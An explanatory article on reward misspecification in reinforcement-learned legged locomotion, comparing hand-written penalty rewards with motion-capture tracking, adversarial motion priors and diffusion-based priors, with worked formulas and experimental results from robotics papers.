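# Do motion priors solve reward misspecification in learned locomotion, or move it into the data and the style terms?

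## Why hand-written walking rewards go wrong

In learned locomotion, a legged robot or animated character learns to walk by trial and error, usually in a physics simulator. Engineers write a reward, a formula that scores each moment of movement, and an optimization algorithm searches for the walking controller with the highest total score. That controller often moves in a way that looks absurd or would break a real machine. Researchers call the underlying problem reward misspecification, meaning that the behavior that scores highest differs from the behavior the designer wants.

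Since 2018, a common remedy has been to reward movement that resembles recordings of humans or animals. Some systems follow one recording frame by frame, while others use a motion prior, a model trained on a motion dataset to score how closely any movement resembles the data. Researchers disagree about how well this corrects the failures of hand-written rewards.

### How a policy learns to walk

A physics simulator models the body's masses, joints and motors, and computes how the body moves over the next time step, a fraction of a second, including its contacts with the ground. The state describes the body at one time step by its joint angles and velocities, orientation and speed. The policy is a neural network that takes in the state, or the part of it that the robot's sensors can measure, and outputs an action. In walking, the action is usually a target angle for every joint, which a simple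 feedback rule converts into motor torques. The simulator then advances to the next state, and the reward function returns a number, the reward for that step.

Training adjusts the network's parameters θ to maximize the expected return:

J(θ) = E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ]

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, the sum runs over a whole trial, and E is the average over many trials. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, a reward one hundred steps ahead counts about 37 percent as much as an immediate one. Most work on walking uses policy gradient methods. In these methods, the policy tries actions with some randomness, and the algorithm makes an action more likely if the return after it was higher than expected from that state (Peng, Abbeel and colleagues, 2018, *DeepMimic*).

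Learning to walk involves a very large search. In *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions* (2022), Escontrela, Peng and colleagues trained a four-legged robot using 5,280 simulated copies at once, gathering about 4.2 years of simulated experience in 16 hours. During such a search, the reward is the algorithm's only information about what the designer wants.

### What a reward for forward progress leaves open

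An early and well-documented example comes from DeepMind. Heess, TB and colleagues (2017), in *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*, trained a simulated humanoid with 21 actuated joint axes to cross courses full of gaps, hurdles and walls. Its reward at each step was:

r = min(vₓ, v_max) − 0.005(vₓ² + v_y²) − 0.05y² − 0.02‖u‖² + 0.02

The first term rewards forward speed vₓ up to a cap, usually 4 meters per second. Small terms penalize speed, distance y from the middle of the track, and the control signals u that drive the joints. The final constant is a bonus for every step without a fall. A trial ended early if the head came too close to the feet or, in a second variant, to the ground.

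The formula has no term for the arms, the posture of the back or the symmetry of the stride, and the control penalty affects them only weakly. If each control signal runs from −1 to 1, driving six joints at full strength lowers the reward by 0.12 per step, which is offset by about 12 centimeters per second of extra speed. Training therefore favors an arm movement that helps a little, however it looks, and does little to discourage a useless one because the penalty is so small.

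Heess and colleagues reported "entertaining but visually unsatisfactory gaits". Science Space Robots' *Google's DeepMind AI Learns How to Walk* described the legs in the accompanying video as moving in a familiar way while the arms flail in the air or over the head. With identical settings and different random seeds, the humanoid learned markedly different gaits, and some of these differences were not reflected in learning speed or final performance. Several runs on each terrain produced good-looking gaits. Flailing and walking well therefore earned nearly the same reward, and chance determined which the humanoid learned.

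Heess and colleagues deliberately kept the reward simple to see which skills varied terrain would bring out. The humanoid did learn to jump gaps and steer around walls, so the result was not a failure by the paper's own aim. In their announcement of the work, *Producing flexible behaviours in simulated environments*, Heess, Merel and Wang (2017) described the objective as moving forward without falling and acknowledged that the resulting movements often do not look human.

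Even the pose in which each trial starts can affect the gait a humanoid learns. In a companion paper, *Learning human behaviors from motion capture by adversarial imitation*, Merel, Tassa and colleagues (2017) trained a more complex humanoid to run forward. It learned an "extremely unnatural sideways skip" when trials began from random poses. With the same kind of objective but starting poses taken from human recordings, it learned a gait that was still awkward but visibly closer to running.

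Such gaits mostly just look bad on an animated character, but they can damage a robot. Escontrela and colleagues trained a policy for the A1, a small four-legged robot, using only a task reward, the part of the reward that specifies the goal. Here the goal was to match a commanded speed and turning rate. The policy matched the commands closely by vibrating the robot's feet violently against the ground. The researchers judged this motion too dangerous for the hardware and never ran the policy on the real robot. This is an exploit gait in the full sense because it depends on both a gap in the reward and inaccuracies in the simulator's physics.

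### What the added terms forbid

The usual response is to add penalties. Escontrela and colleagues list a typical hand-written reward, which they credit to *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues, 2021). Two terms reward the task, with up to 1.0 for matching the commanded speed and up to 0.5 for matching the turning rate. The other 13 terms concern how the robot moves. Each term is a measured quantity multiplied by a scale, and the reward is their sum.

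| Terms | Scales | What they discourage |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical speed of the trunk; roll and pitch rate; tilt | −2; −0.05; −0.01 | Bouncing, rocking and leaning |
| Joint torque; joint acceleration; change of action between steps | −1 × 10⁻⁵; −2.5 × 10⁻⁷; −0.01 | Straining, jerking and vibrating |
| Joint past its lower limit; joint past its upper limit; torque past its limit | −10; −10; −0.0002 | Movements outside the hardware's range |
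| Contact by parts other than the feet; excessive contact force; early end of the trial | −1; −1; −0.5 | Crawling on the knees, stamping and falling |
| Time each foot spends in the air | +1 | Shuffling in short, quick steps |

Twelve of the 13 terms are penalties, and most correspond to something a robot has done in simulation. Later papers give similar reasons for similar terms. *FT-WBC* (2026) penalizes vertical trunk speed to suppress height oscillation. *Multi-Domain Motion Embedding* (2025) uses the air-time reward to discourage shuffling and penalizes sliding feet and an overly wide stance, even though it also rewards its robots for tracking a reference motion. Heess and colleagues left the arms free, but some newer rewards include a term for them. *FORGE* (2026), a humanoid controller, specifies hand trajectories as a function of the commanded speed and rewards the robot for following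 them.

The scales run from −10 to −2.5 × 10⁻⁷, a factor of forty million. A reader cannot tell from the list which term will dominate, because each scale multiplies a quantity with its own units and typical size. A joint passes its limit by a fraction of a radian, for example, while joint accelerations can reach hundreds of radians per second squared. The designer finds out which terms dominate by training, watching and adjusting, and published choices differ widely as a result. Rudin and colleagues' own list has nine terms, including the two for the task. It also gives matching the commanded speed a scale of 1, but it scales its collision penalty by 0.001, where Escontrela and colleagues' version uses 1.

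Peng and colleagues concluded in 2018 that such penalties take considerable insight to design and often help only modestly. Merel and colleagues noted that the design work must be repeated for every new behavior. Changing the robot can also require retuning. Rudin and colleagues used the same reward for two models of the four-legged ANYmal robot and a version carrying an arm, but had to lower the torque penalties for the smaller A1.

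Long lists of reward terms are not always necessary either. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) observe that humanoid rewards often have more than 20 terms, but they obtained robust walking on two real humanoids with fewer than ten. However, they also specify some of the behavior outside the reward. They end a trial when any part of the robot except the feet touches the ground, and they use a separate training technique to encourage symmetric steps. They also state that they are not trying to enforce a particular style. Their result is good evidence that a short reward can produce a usable walk, but weaker evidence about rewards for a particular style of walking.

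### Missing terms, wrong terms and wrong weights

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey about language models, defines a reward as misspecified when it fails to preserve the order of preference that the true objective implies. Under this definition, a walking reward is misspecified if the designer prefers gait A to gait B but the reward ranks B higher or ranks them equal. A reward can fail in three ways, and each calls for a different repair.

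When a term is missing, the reward doesn't measure something the designer cares about, as with the humanoid's arms. Rudin and colleagues had the same problem when they applied their reward to Cassie, a two-legged robot. It did not develop a walking gait until they added a reward for standing on one foot. In *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026), a four-legged robot scraped its calves along the ground when moving backward, so its designers added contact penalties.

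A reward term is wrong when it measures a poor proxy for what the designer wants. In *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026), an obstacle-course policy trained from scratch tended to stop in front of the hardest obstacles to avoid falling. The reward for matching the commanded speed falls off exponentially with the error. With the width Rudin and colleagues used in their own reward, a robot commanded to move at 1 meter per second earns 1.0 at that speed, 0.37 at half of it and 0.02 at a standstill. A robot that slows down to climb therefore loses most of the reward and still risks a fall. The designers wanted progress, so *Light-Loco-Parkour* adds a bonus that accepts a wider range of speeds, which the robot can still earn while it climbs.

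A reward can include the right terms but give them the wrong weights. Rudin and colleagues' four-legged robots always learned to trot, but they often dragged a leg or held the body too high or too low until the researchers tuned the weights, leaving the terms themselves unchanged.

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) use a similar classification: misweighting, choosing the wrong quantity (which includes leaving out a cost) and measuring over too narrow a range. They built nine faulty rewards for traffic control, epidemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game. By their count, true performance dropped in one of the four cases of misweighting and in three of the four where the quantity was wrong. Nine cases are too few to establish a rule, and none involved walking, but they suggest that tuning weights addresses the milder fault. Pan and colleagues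 also found that more capable policies often earned more of the faulty reward and less of the true one, so a reward that worked for a weak optimizer may fail with a stronger one.

Adding a positive term to fix one problem can create another, because it gives the policy one more reward to collect without doing the task. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning and Value Optimization for Challenging Quadruped Locomotion* (2025) rewarded a robot for keeping its feet on footholds it had already reached, because it tended to step off them at once. The reward then needed another term to rule out a policy that stands still and collects the rewards for staying put, not slipping and moving smoothly.

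### The dispute and how to judge it

Recorded motion could avoid this cycle. A few seconds of a dog trotting contain the posture, rhythm and foot clearance that the 13 terms are meant to describe, so nobody has to list them. Escontrela and colleagues argue for this reason that a motion prior can replace the hand-written terms, and they tested one against the reward in the table above.

Li, Hutter and Krause (2025) give the clearest basis for the opposing view in *Feature-Based vs. GAN-Based Learning from Demonstrations*. Many motion priors rely on a discriminator, a network trained to tell the dataset's movements from the policy's. Someone has to choose which features of the movement the discriminator receives, and Li and colleagues compare that choice to choosing the terms of a reward. The numerical scaling of those features then acts as a hidden set of weights. On this account, a missing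 feature, an unsuitable recording or a badly scaled input could reproduce each of the three faults in a new place. Hand-written terms also remain in use alongside motion priors. *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a motion prior but still sets a weight of 150 on jump height, with a penalty to stop the robot from collecting that reward through small hops. Hand-written terms can also enter through the data. *PALO* (Miao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) took its reference motion from a policy first trained with such terms.

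Three questions make the disagreement testable. One is whether the highest-scoring behavior still differs from the intended one. The answer depends on the reward itself, not on which behavior a given training run finds. Nobody can directly compute the highest-scoring gait for a humanoid, so a good gait after training is only partial evidence that the two behaviors match. Heess and colleagues, for example, obtained some good-looking gaits from a reward that did not favor them over flailing.

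Some difference will nearly always remain, so it also matters how harmful the remaining error is. A robot that hammers its feet on the floor is likely to wreck its motors, while one that walks slightly slower than commanded is not.

Errors in hand-written rewards are fairly easy to see and repair. An engineer who sees a calf scraping the ground can add a penalty for it and test the change in a training run of a few minutes. This advantage shrinks as the reward gains more terms and they interact. Li and colleagues rate the interpretability of explicit feature-by-feature rewards as high and that of discriminator-based rewards as low to moderate.

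A remedy can pass one of these tests and fail another. A prior learned from dog recordings might stop the robot's feet from vibrating, which would greatly reduce the harm, but also teach it a slight limp that was in the recordings. The limp would not appear in any line of the reward, so an engineer would have to search the data for its cause.

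## How recorded motion is turned into a reward

A motion-capture recording lists the positions of a body's joints over time. It does not include the forces that moved the body, so a policy still has to find its own motor commands by trial and error. During training, a formula compares the simulated movement with the recorded one and returns a number as the reward. Since 2018 researchers have mainly based this reward on frame-by-frame comparison with one clip, the output of a discriminator or, more recently, the prediction error of a generative model trained in advance.

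### Tracking one clip frame by frame

DeepMimic, the system that Peng and colleagues published in 2018, rewards a simulated character for matching a short clip. Each skill came from roughly half a second to five seconds of motion capture. For a T-Rex and a dragon, which nobody can record, artists posed the character by hand. The reward at each time step t is:

rₜ = 0.7 rₜᴵ + 0.3 rₜᴳ

Here rᴵ is the tracking reward, rᴳ is the task reward and 0.7 is the style weight, the factor that sets how much imitation counts against the task. The tracking reward has four terms:

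rᴵ = 0.65 rᵖ + 0.1 rᵛ + 0.15 rᵉ + 0.1 rᶜ

| Term | Formula | Score for a sample error |
|---|---|---|
| Pose, rᵖ | exp(−2 Σⱼ ‖q̂ⱼ ⊖ qⱼ‖²) | 0.82 if ten joints are each 0.1 radians (6 degrees) off |
| Velocity, rᵛ | exp(−0.1 Σⱼ ‖ω̂ⱼ − ωⱼ‖²) | 0.37 if ten joints each turn 1 radian per second too fast |
| End effectors (hands and feet), rᵉ | exp(−40 Σₑ ‖p̂ₑ − pₑ‖²) | 0.67 if one hand is 10 centimeters off |
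| Center of mass, rᶜ | exp(−10 ‖p̂꜀ − p꜀‖²) | 0.90 if it is 10 centimeters off |

A hat marks a value from the clip. The orientation of joint j is qⱼ, its angular velocity is ωⱼ, and p is a position in meters. The operator ⊖ gives the rotation between two orientations, in radians. The clip supplies only poses, so the system computes target velocities from the change between successive frames.

Every term equals 1 for a perfect match and falls toward 0 as the error grows, at a rate set by the number inside its exponential. Because the formula adds up the squared errors before taking the exponential, a single joint 1.5 radians off brings the pose term down to 0.01, even if all the others match exactly. The curve is also nearly flat far from the clip. Reducing that joint's error from 2 radians to 1.8 raises the pose term by only about 0.001, so a policy that moves very differently from the clip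 gets little indication of how to improve.

The target pose changes from frame to frame, so DeepMimic adds a phase variable φ to the policy's inputs to indicate which frame comes next. The phase rises from 0 at the start of the clip to 1 at the end, then resets to 0 if the motion repeats, as in walking. It advances at a constant rate whatever happens to the character, so after a stumble the character cannot pause and then resume the stride where it left off. Peng and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

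Adding the task reward lets the character depart from the clip where the task requires it. A humanoid trained only to imitate a spin kick hit a randomly placed target in 19 percent of trials, compared with 99 percent when the task reward was added. When the task was to throw a ball at a target with a baseball pitch, the success rate was 5 percent without the task reward and 75 percent with it.

### Where trials start and when they end

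DeepMimic starts each training trial at a random point in the clip, with the character already in the recorded pose and moving at the recorded speed. Peng and colleagues call this reference state initialization. It is not part of the reward formula, but it strongly affects what the character learns.

A backflip shows why this helps. A character that always starts from standing has to jump, rotate and land before it learns that a full rotation earns a high reward. Until it can land, jumping lowers its return, so training discourages the jump. If some trials start in mid-air, the character can learn the landing first, and jumping then raises its return.

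The other part is early termination, which ends a trial when the torso, the head or another chosen body part touches the ground. The character earns nothing for the remaining time. Without this rule, some policies made the character fall over and copy the movement while lying on the floor, which still matched many of the joint angles. Early termination also keeps the training data from filling up with examples of the character struggling on the ground.

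Peng and colleagues removed each technique in turn and measured the return on a scale from 0 to 1. The backflip scored 0.791 with both techniques, 0.730 without reference starts and 0.379 without early termination. Although removing reference starts lowered the score only slightly, the character never flipped and instead made a small backward hop and stayed upright. Walking scored between 0.974 and 0.981 in all three conditions, so these techniques matter much more for acrobatics than for an ordinary gait.

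DeepMimic can also use several clips at once by computing the tracking reward for each and keeping the highest. This worked for five clips of walking and turning, but with clips as different as a sideflip and a frontflip, the policy could end up imitating only some of them. Later tracking systems handled larger collections by adding a motion planner, a separate program that chooses which clip the character should follow at each moment.

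### Learning the comparison with a discriminator

*AMP* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2021) removed the need to choose a clip. Its method, adversarial motion priors, uses a discriminator to score how well a movement fits the dataset as a whole, and rewards the policy for movements that the discriminator classifies as recorded. The method adapts generative adversarial imitation learning, in which a discriminator classifies pairs of states and actions. Motion capture contains no actions, so AMP's discriminator classifies pairs of successive states instead.

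The discriminator does not receive the full state. A feature map Φ first reduces each state to:

- the linear and angular velocity of the pelvis;
- the rotation and velocity of every joint;
- the positions of the hands and feet relative to the body.

These features don't describe the task, so the same dataset can be used to train a character to walk to a target or dribble a ball. The choice of features affects what the policy learns. Without joint velocities among the features, a character that was supposed to roll held a fixed pose on the ground.

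Training adjusts the discriminator D to minimize the following loss, where s and s′ are successive states:

E_data[(D(Φ(s), Φ(s′)) − 1)²] + E_policy[(D(Φ(s), Φ(s′)) + 1)²] + (w/2) E_data[‖∇D‖²]

The first two terms are a least-squares regression that trains the discriminator to output +1 for recorded transitions and −1 for the policy's. Earlier adversarial methods usually trained it to output a probability, which flattens out near 0 and 1, so the policy gets almost no signal about which changes would help when the output is close to either limit. Squared error reduces this problem.

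The third term, the gradient penalty (w = 10), penalizes the discriminator if its output changes steeply around recorded transitions. A steep slope there would reward the policy for moving past the recorded motion instead of settling on it, and training could then oscillate. Peng and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time and found that this penalty was the most important. Without it, performance fluctuated widely during training and the final movements had visible flaws.

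The style reward converts the discriminator's output into a number between 0 and 1:

rˢ = max[0, 1 − 0.25(D − 1)²]

An output of 1 earns the full reward, 0 earns 0.75, and −1 or less earns nothing. The reward also falls if the output rises above 1. AMP then adds the task reward with equal weight:

r = 0.5 rᴳ + 0.5 rˢ

The discriminator and the policy train together in a repeating loop:

1. The policy runs a batch of trials. Each starts from a random state in the dataset and, on most tasks, ends if any part except the feet touches the ground.
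2. The discriminator scores every transition, and the program computes the style reward and adds the task reward.
3. The new trials go into a buffer that also holds trials from earlier rounds, which keeps the discriminator from fitting only the latest batch.
4. The discriminator trains on transitions drawn from the dataset and the buffer.
5. The policy trains on the new trials, using the rewards from step 2.

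AMP needs no phase variable because it never compares the character with a particular frame of a clip. The policy can therefore combine motions from separate clips. Given clips of walking and clips of punching, a humanoid learned to walk up to a target and then punch it. Training each policy took 100 to 300 million simulated steps.

This freedom makes the imitation somewhat less accurate. Peng and colleagues also trained AMP on single clips and compared it with DeepMimic-style tracking, after adjusting for differences in timing. The average joint position error was 3.0 centimeters with AMP and 1.8 with tracking for walking, and 7.5 and 2.8 centimeters for running. Tracking was closer on most clips, though AMP did better on a sideflip and a spin.

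### What an ideal discriminator would reward

The AMP formulas do not directly show which movements earn a high style reward, because the discriminator's output depends on training. A short derivation gives the answer for an idealized case. Let x be a transition, p_data(x) its probability density in the dataset and p_policy(x) its density in the policy's own movement. Without the gradient penalty, the discriminator's loss is:

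∫ [p_data(x)(D(x) − 1)² + p_policy(x)(D(x) + 1)²] dx

Suppose the discriminator can output any value for any transition, independently of the others. The best output at each x then minimizes the expression in brackets. Setting its derivative with respect to D to zero gives:

p_data(D − 1) + p_policy(D + 1) = 0

D = (p_data − p_policy) / (p_data + p_policy)

This is the average of the two targets, +1 and −1, weighted by how often the transition comes from each source. *Least Squares Generative Adversarial Networks* (2016), which introduced this loss for generating images, derives the ideal discriminator for any pair of targets. Subtracting 1 from D gives −2p_policy / (p_data + p_policy), and putting that into the style reward gives:

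rˢ = 1 − (p_policy / (p_data + p_policy))²

| Where the transition occurs | D | Style reward |
|---|---|---|
| In the policy's movement but never in the data | −1 | 0 |
| Three times as often in the policy's movement as in the data | −0.5 | 0.44 |
| Equally often in both | 0 | 0.75 |
| Three times as often in the data as in the policy's movement | 0.5 | 0.94 |

A movement that is absent from the dataset earns no style reward, however well it serves the task. This is the mathematical basis for the hope that recordings will prevent gaits that exploit the reward. But such a movement can still earn the task reward, which is up to half of the maximum total when the two rewards are weighted equally.

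The style reward for a movement also depends on how often the policy already makes it. If the policy trots three times as often as the animals in the data, trotting earns 0.44, while a gait it uses far less often than they do earns close to 1. This encourages the policy to match the dataset's mix of movements.

The policy's average style reward confirms this, because it cannot exceed 0.75 and reaches 0.75 only when the two distributions match exactly. Let u be p_data / p_policy. Each transition falls short of the full reward of 1 by 1/(1 + u)², which is convex in u. The average of u over the policy's own movement is at most 1, so by Jensen's inequality the average shortfall is at least 1/4.

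Peng and colleagues support their choice of loss by citing the image-generation paper's proof that least-squares training minimizes the Pearson χ² divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. The proof requires the generator to aim for a discriminator output one unit below the target for real data, which here means aiming for 0. AMP's reward is highest when the output is 1, so the proof does not strictly apply, although the argument from the average also favors matching the data.

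In practice, the policy updates against a discriminator that stays fixed within each round, so its best response is to concentrate on the movements that score highest in that round. Alternating between policy and discriminator updates is not guaranteed to end with the policy matching the full dataset. Peng and colleagues report that AMP is prone to mode collapse, in which the policy reproduces only a few of the behaviors in the dataset.

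The derivation also ignores the gradient penalty and the limited capacity of a real network, both of which change the result considerably. AMP's largest dataset contained 434 seconds of motion, and almost every movement a policy makes will differ slightly from all of it. A discriminator with unlimited capacity could memorize the recordings and give everything else −1, so the reward would not guide the policy toward them. Limited capacity and the penalty make the output vary more smoothly, so a near match earns partial reward. For the same reason, the reward of 0 for movements absent from the recordings is only approximate. Training constrains the output only around transitions the discriminator was trained on, and its scores for very different movements can be too high or too low.

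### Training the prior once and freezing it

AMP trains a new discriminator for every policy and needs the original recordings each time. *SMP* (Mu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a finished discriminator could be frozen and reused to train a new policy on the same task, using 12 walking styles. A separate classifier recognized the intended style 96 percent of the time with ordinary AMP, but only 21 percent with a frozen discriminator. The discriminator had learned to separate the recordings from one policy's movements, and the new policy found other movements that the discriminator scored too highly.

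Score-matching motion priors (SMP) instead use a diffusion model, a kind of generative model that learns to remove noise from data. Its training involves only the recordings and no policy. The program takes a clip x of ten frames and adds random noise ε:

xᵢ = √ᾱᵢ x + √(1 − ᾱᵢ) ε

The noise level i runs from 1 to 50, and ᾱᵢ shrinks as i rises, so little of the clip remains at high levels. The network receives xᵢ and predicts the noise. Training minimizes the squared difference between this prediction, ε̂, and the true noise, ε. To separate noise from motion, the network must learn from the dataset what recorded motion looks like. Its parameters stay fixed after this stage.

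To score a policy, the program takes the last ten frames of simulated motion, adds noise that it knows exactly, and has the network predict that noise. If the motion resembles the recordings, the prediction is close. If it does not, the network treats part of the unfamiliar motion as noise and the error grows. The style reward is:

r = exp(−(wₛ/3) Σᵢ ‖ε̂ᵢ − εᵢ‖²), for i = 22, 15 and 8

The constant wₛ sets how sharply the reward falls as the error grows. Using three noise levels balances reliability against detail. Heavy noise makes even a strange movement resemble the training data, so the prediction stays reliable, but it also hides small faults. Light noise leaves jitter visible, though the scores become less reliable for movements far from the data.

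Earlier methods used one random noise level per evaluation, which made the reward very noisy. When Mu and colleagues scored the same clip 1,024 times, the variance of the error was 1.14 with a random level and about 0.00001 with SMP's three fixed levels. For a backflip, the fixed levels reduced the average position error from 19.5 to 6.9 centimeters. SMP also divides the error at each level by its running average, because typical errors differ greatly between levels. Removing this step tripled the average position error over three acrobatic skills.

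The diffusion model can also generate the poses in which trials start, replacing the random frames that DeepMimic and AMP take from the recordings. Once the model is trained, designers no longer need the dataset. Mu and colleagues trained one model on more than 20 hours of walking in 100 styles and selected a style with a label. They could also combine styles, taking the arm movements from one and the leg movements from another.

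SMP matched AMP's accuracy in imitating six single clips, with an average error of 4.6 centimeters for both. It also worked on a real Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints. SMP's larger model slowed training, which took 11.5 hours in one comparison, compared with 6.2 for AMP.

Because its prior is frozen, SMP gives a movement the same reward throughout training, apart from the effects of the running average and the small remaining noise. A discriminator's score changes with the policy, which can make training unstable, but the ideal discriminator also lowers the reward for movements that the policy overuses. A frozen prior doesn't make this correction, so a policy can keep earning a high reward by repeating one well-scored gait. Mu and colleagues report that SMP, too, is susceptible to mode collapse, especially with large datasets.

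### What current humanoid robots use

Most recent systems for whole-body control of humanoids descend from DeepMimic. Li and colleagues' 2025 survey places the 2024 and 2025 humanoid controllers ExBody2, OmniH2O, TWIST and GMT among the methods that compare explicit features with a reference. *ω-0* (2026), a paper on a model for humanoids that walk and handle objects, describes motion tracking by reinforcement learning as a standard approach to humanoid control.

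*What Matters in Humanoid General Motion Tracking?* (Amadio and Mingo Hoffman, 2026) gives a full example for the Unitree G1. The reward has eight tracking terms of the form exp(−e/σ²), where e is a squared error and σ sets the tolerance. These terms cover the position and orientation of the robot's base and body parts, the velocities of the body parts, and the positions and velocities of the joints. Each term has a weight of 0.5 or 1, and together they add at most 6.5 to the reward per step.

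Four hand-written penalties remain, for hard footfalls, sliding feet, abrupt changes of action and joints that exceed their limits. The joint-limit penalty has a scale of −10, the same as in Escontrela and colleagues' hand-written list. *General Humanoid Whole-Body Control via Pretraining and Fast Adaptation* (2026) describes motion tracking as "eliminating manual reward engineering", which is an overstatement for a reward with 12 hand-set weights.

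The training procedure has changed more than the reward. The policy now receives the reference motion itself rather than relying on a phase variable. Its inputs include the target joint angles and velocities and the body's intended speed, height and tilt. One policy can therefore follow many clips, and Amadio and Mingo Hoffman trained theirs on 11,151. Trials still start at random points in the data, but more often in clips and at moments that the robot tracks badly. A trial ends when selected body parts stray too far from the reference, which is stricter than waiting for a fall. In simulation, the robot completed all 1,024 test motions without falling.

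Datasets have also grown. *SONIC* (2025), a tracking controller for humanoids, released a substantial part of its motion-capture data, and the public part contains 142,220 sequences from 522 people.

A tracking policy of this kind needs a reference motion while the robot is operating. That suits a robot copying a human operator, but it is inconvenient for one that should walk where a joystick points. After training, an AMP policy needs only the task goal. In *HuMBLE*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) at the RAI Institute and Boston Dynamics also removed the need for a reference motion after training, but used tracking rewards. They first trained a teacher policy to track about three hours of human walking, running and turning, then trained a smaller policy to reproduce the teacher's behavior using only the robot's own sensor readings and a commanded velocity.

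This smaller policy was unreliable for commands that the recordings did not cover. In a final stage, the team trained it on two tasks together, rewarding it in one for following arbitrary velocity commands and in the other for tracking the human data, which preserved the style. The finished controller runs on two Boston Dynamics Atlas models and the Unitree G1 without any reference motion. On the simulated G1, its joint angles differed from the recordings by an average of 0.055 radians, compared with 0.033 for the teacher, which received the full reference.

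Zhang and colleagues avoided a discriminator because adversarial training can be sensitive to how the reward is scaled and how the discriminator is designed, and because the resulting style reward gives a designer only indirect control over the movement. Some recent humanoid work still relies on a motion prior, including *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning*.

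## The case that motion data supplies the missing specification

Advocates of using recordings argue that people cannwrite down everything that makes movement natural, but recordings capture it, along with useful properties that nobody listed. They conclude that a policy that stays close to the recordings will have those properties too.

The argument for motion data starts from the difficulty of describing movement. Most adults walk without effort, but few could say how far the pelvis should turn with each step or when the ankle should push off. Peng and colleagues wrote in their DeepMimic paper that people struggle to explain the strategies behind their own skills, and struggle even more to build them into a controller. Some researchers who work without motion recordings concede much of this. *Reduced-Order Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Demonstration-Free Humanoid Locomotion* (2025)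 calls reward design notoriously difficult because a policy's behavior is so sensitive to the choice and weighting of reward terms.

A recording can also capture useful properties that its maker never thought about. A healthy dog wastes little energy when it trots and doesn't injure its legs by slamming its paws into the ground, so a recording of its trot captures a movement that is both efficient and safe for the legs.

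The last step, that the policy inherits what the recording shows, is the least secure. Efficiency and impact depend on forces, which a recording does not contain. Choi, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion*, warn that similar poses do not imply similar motor work. A robot's limbs differ from human limbs in mass and joint arrangement, and its motors have to supply the elastic energy that tendons contribute in humans. Only experiments can settle how much a policy inherits.

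### Three rewards for one four-legged robot

Escontrela and colleagues ran the best-known test on the A1 robot. Their dataset was 4.5 seconds of motion capture from a German Shepherd, in short clips of pacing, trotting, cantering and turning in place. They fitted the dog's movements to the robot's body and trained an AMP discriminator on the result. They weighted the style reward at 0.65 and the task reward at 0.35. Commanded forward speeds ranged from −1 to 2 meters per second.

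They compared this policy with one trained on the task reward alone and one trained on the hand-written reward with 13 style terms. For each policy they measured the actual speed and the cost of transport, which is mechanical power divided by the product of weight and speed. A lower value means more efficient movement. They counted only the power that the motors put into the movement, not the power that the motors absorb when braking.

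| Commanded speed | AMP | 13 hand-written terms | Task reward only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 m/s | 0.36 m/s, cost 1.07 | 0.41 m/s, cost 1.54 | 0.42 m/s, cost 14.03 |
| 0.8 m/s | 0.77 m/s, cost 0.93 | 0.88 m/s, cost 1.37 | 0.82 m/s, cost 8.00 |
| 1.2 m/s | 1.11 m/s, cost 1.02 | 1.28 m/s, cost 1.40 | 1.22 m/s, cost 6.05 |
| 1.6 m/s | 1.52 m/s, cost 1.12 | 1.67 m/s, cost 1.41 | 1.61 m/s, cost 5.18 |

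The task-only policy, which moved by vibrating its feet, matched the commanded speed best and used by far the most energy. The AMP policy used 21 to 32 percent less energy than the policy trained with the hand-written reward. It also fell 4 to 10 percent short of the commanded speed, while the other ran up to 10 percent too fast. The slower pace does not explain AMP's lower energy use, because its highest figure at any speed (1.12) is below the lowest figure for the hand-written reward (1.37).

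The AMP policy's reward had no energy term, so this is good evidence that a policy can learn a property from recordings that its reward doesn't specify. The reward had no term for changing gait either, but the physical robot paced at low speed and switched to a canter when the commanded speed rose from 1 to 2 meters per second. Animals make similar changes, which keep their energy use low as they speed up.

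The result for the hand-written reward weakens this case, because its 13 terms removed 92 to 96 percent of the difference in cost of transport between the task-only policy and AMP. The experiment shows that a few seconds of dog motion can replace those terms, but the terms stopped the vibration too.

That list also offered very little reward for saving energy. Its torque penalty has a scale of 0.00001, so a combined torque of 50 newton-meters reduces the reward by 0.0005 per step, while matching the commanded speed earns up to 1.0. A designer could have raised the penalty, but Escontrela and colleagues did not test a version with a higher one.

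The AMP policy's training also used the dog recordings to set the starting poses for its trials. Escontrela and colleagues do not report whether the other two policies' trials started the same way. Starting poses can matter, since Merel and colleagues' humanoid skipped sideways or ran depending on them. Some of AMP's advantage may therefore come from the starting poses rather than the style reward.

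### A ball carried to its target

An engineer who wants an efficient gait can at least add a term for efficiency. In Peng and colleagues' throwing task, the designers' main intention was missing from the task reward altogether. A simulated humanoid starts with a ball attached to its hand, and the simulator releases the ball at a fixed moment. The target is 2.5 to 3.5 meters away, at roughly chest height. The task reward is:

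rᴳ = 1 if the ball has hit the target, and exp(−4d²) otherwise

Here d is the distance in meters between the ball and the target. The reward is 0.02 at one meter and 0.37 at half a meter. It depends only on the ball's position, so carrying the ball to the target earns as much as throwing it there.

With this reward alone, the humanoid ran toward the target with the ball and succeeded in 93 percent of 100 trials. When the reward also counted resemblance to a recorded baseball pitch, the humanoid threw the ball and succeeded in 75 percent. The reference motion lowered the success rate but produced the throw the designers wanted.

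A designer could have ruled out running with a penalty for leaving the starting spot. But someone would have to see the character run before knowing to add that penalty, and it wouldn't address whatever the character tried next. The recorded pitch discourages running and many other solutions without anyone having to foresee them.

In Peng and colleagues' striking task, by contrast, imitating a recorded motion improved the score. The humanoid hit the target in 55 percent of trials with the task reward alone and in 99 percent when it also imitated a spin kick. The recording probably led the policy to a kick that trial and error would rarely find. Li and colleagues consider this the most underrated benefit of reference motion, which they think mainly makes learning more efficient by steering the search toward plausible movements.

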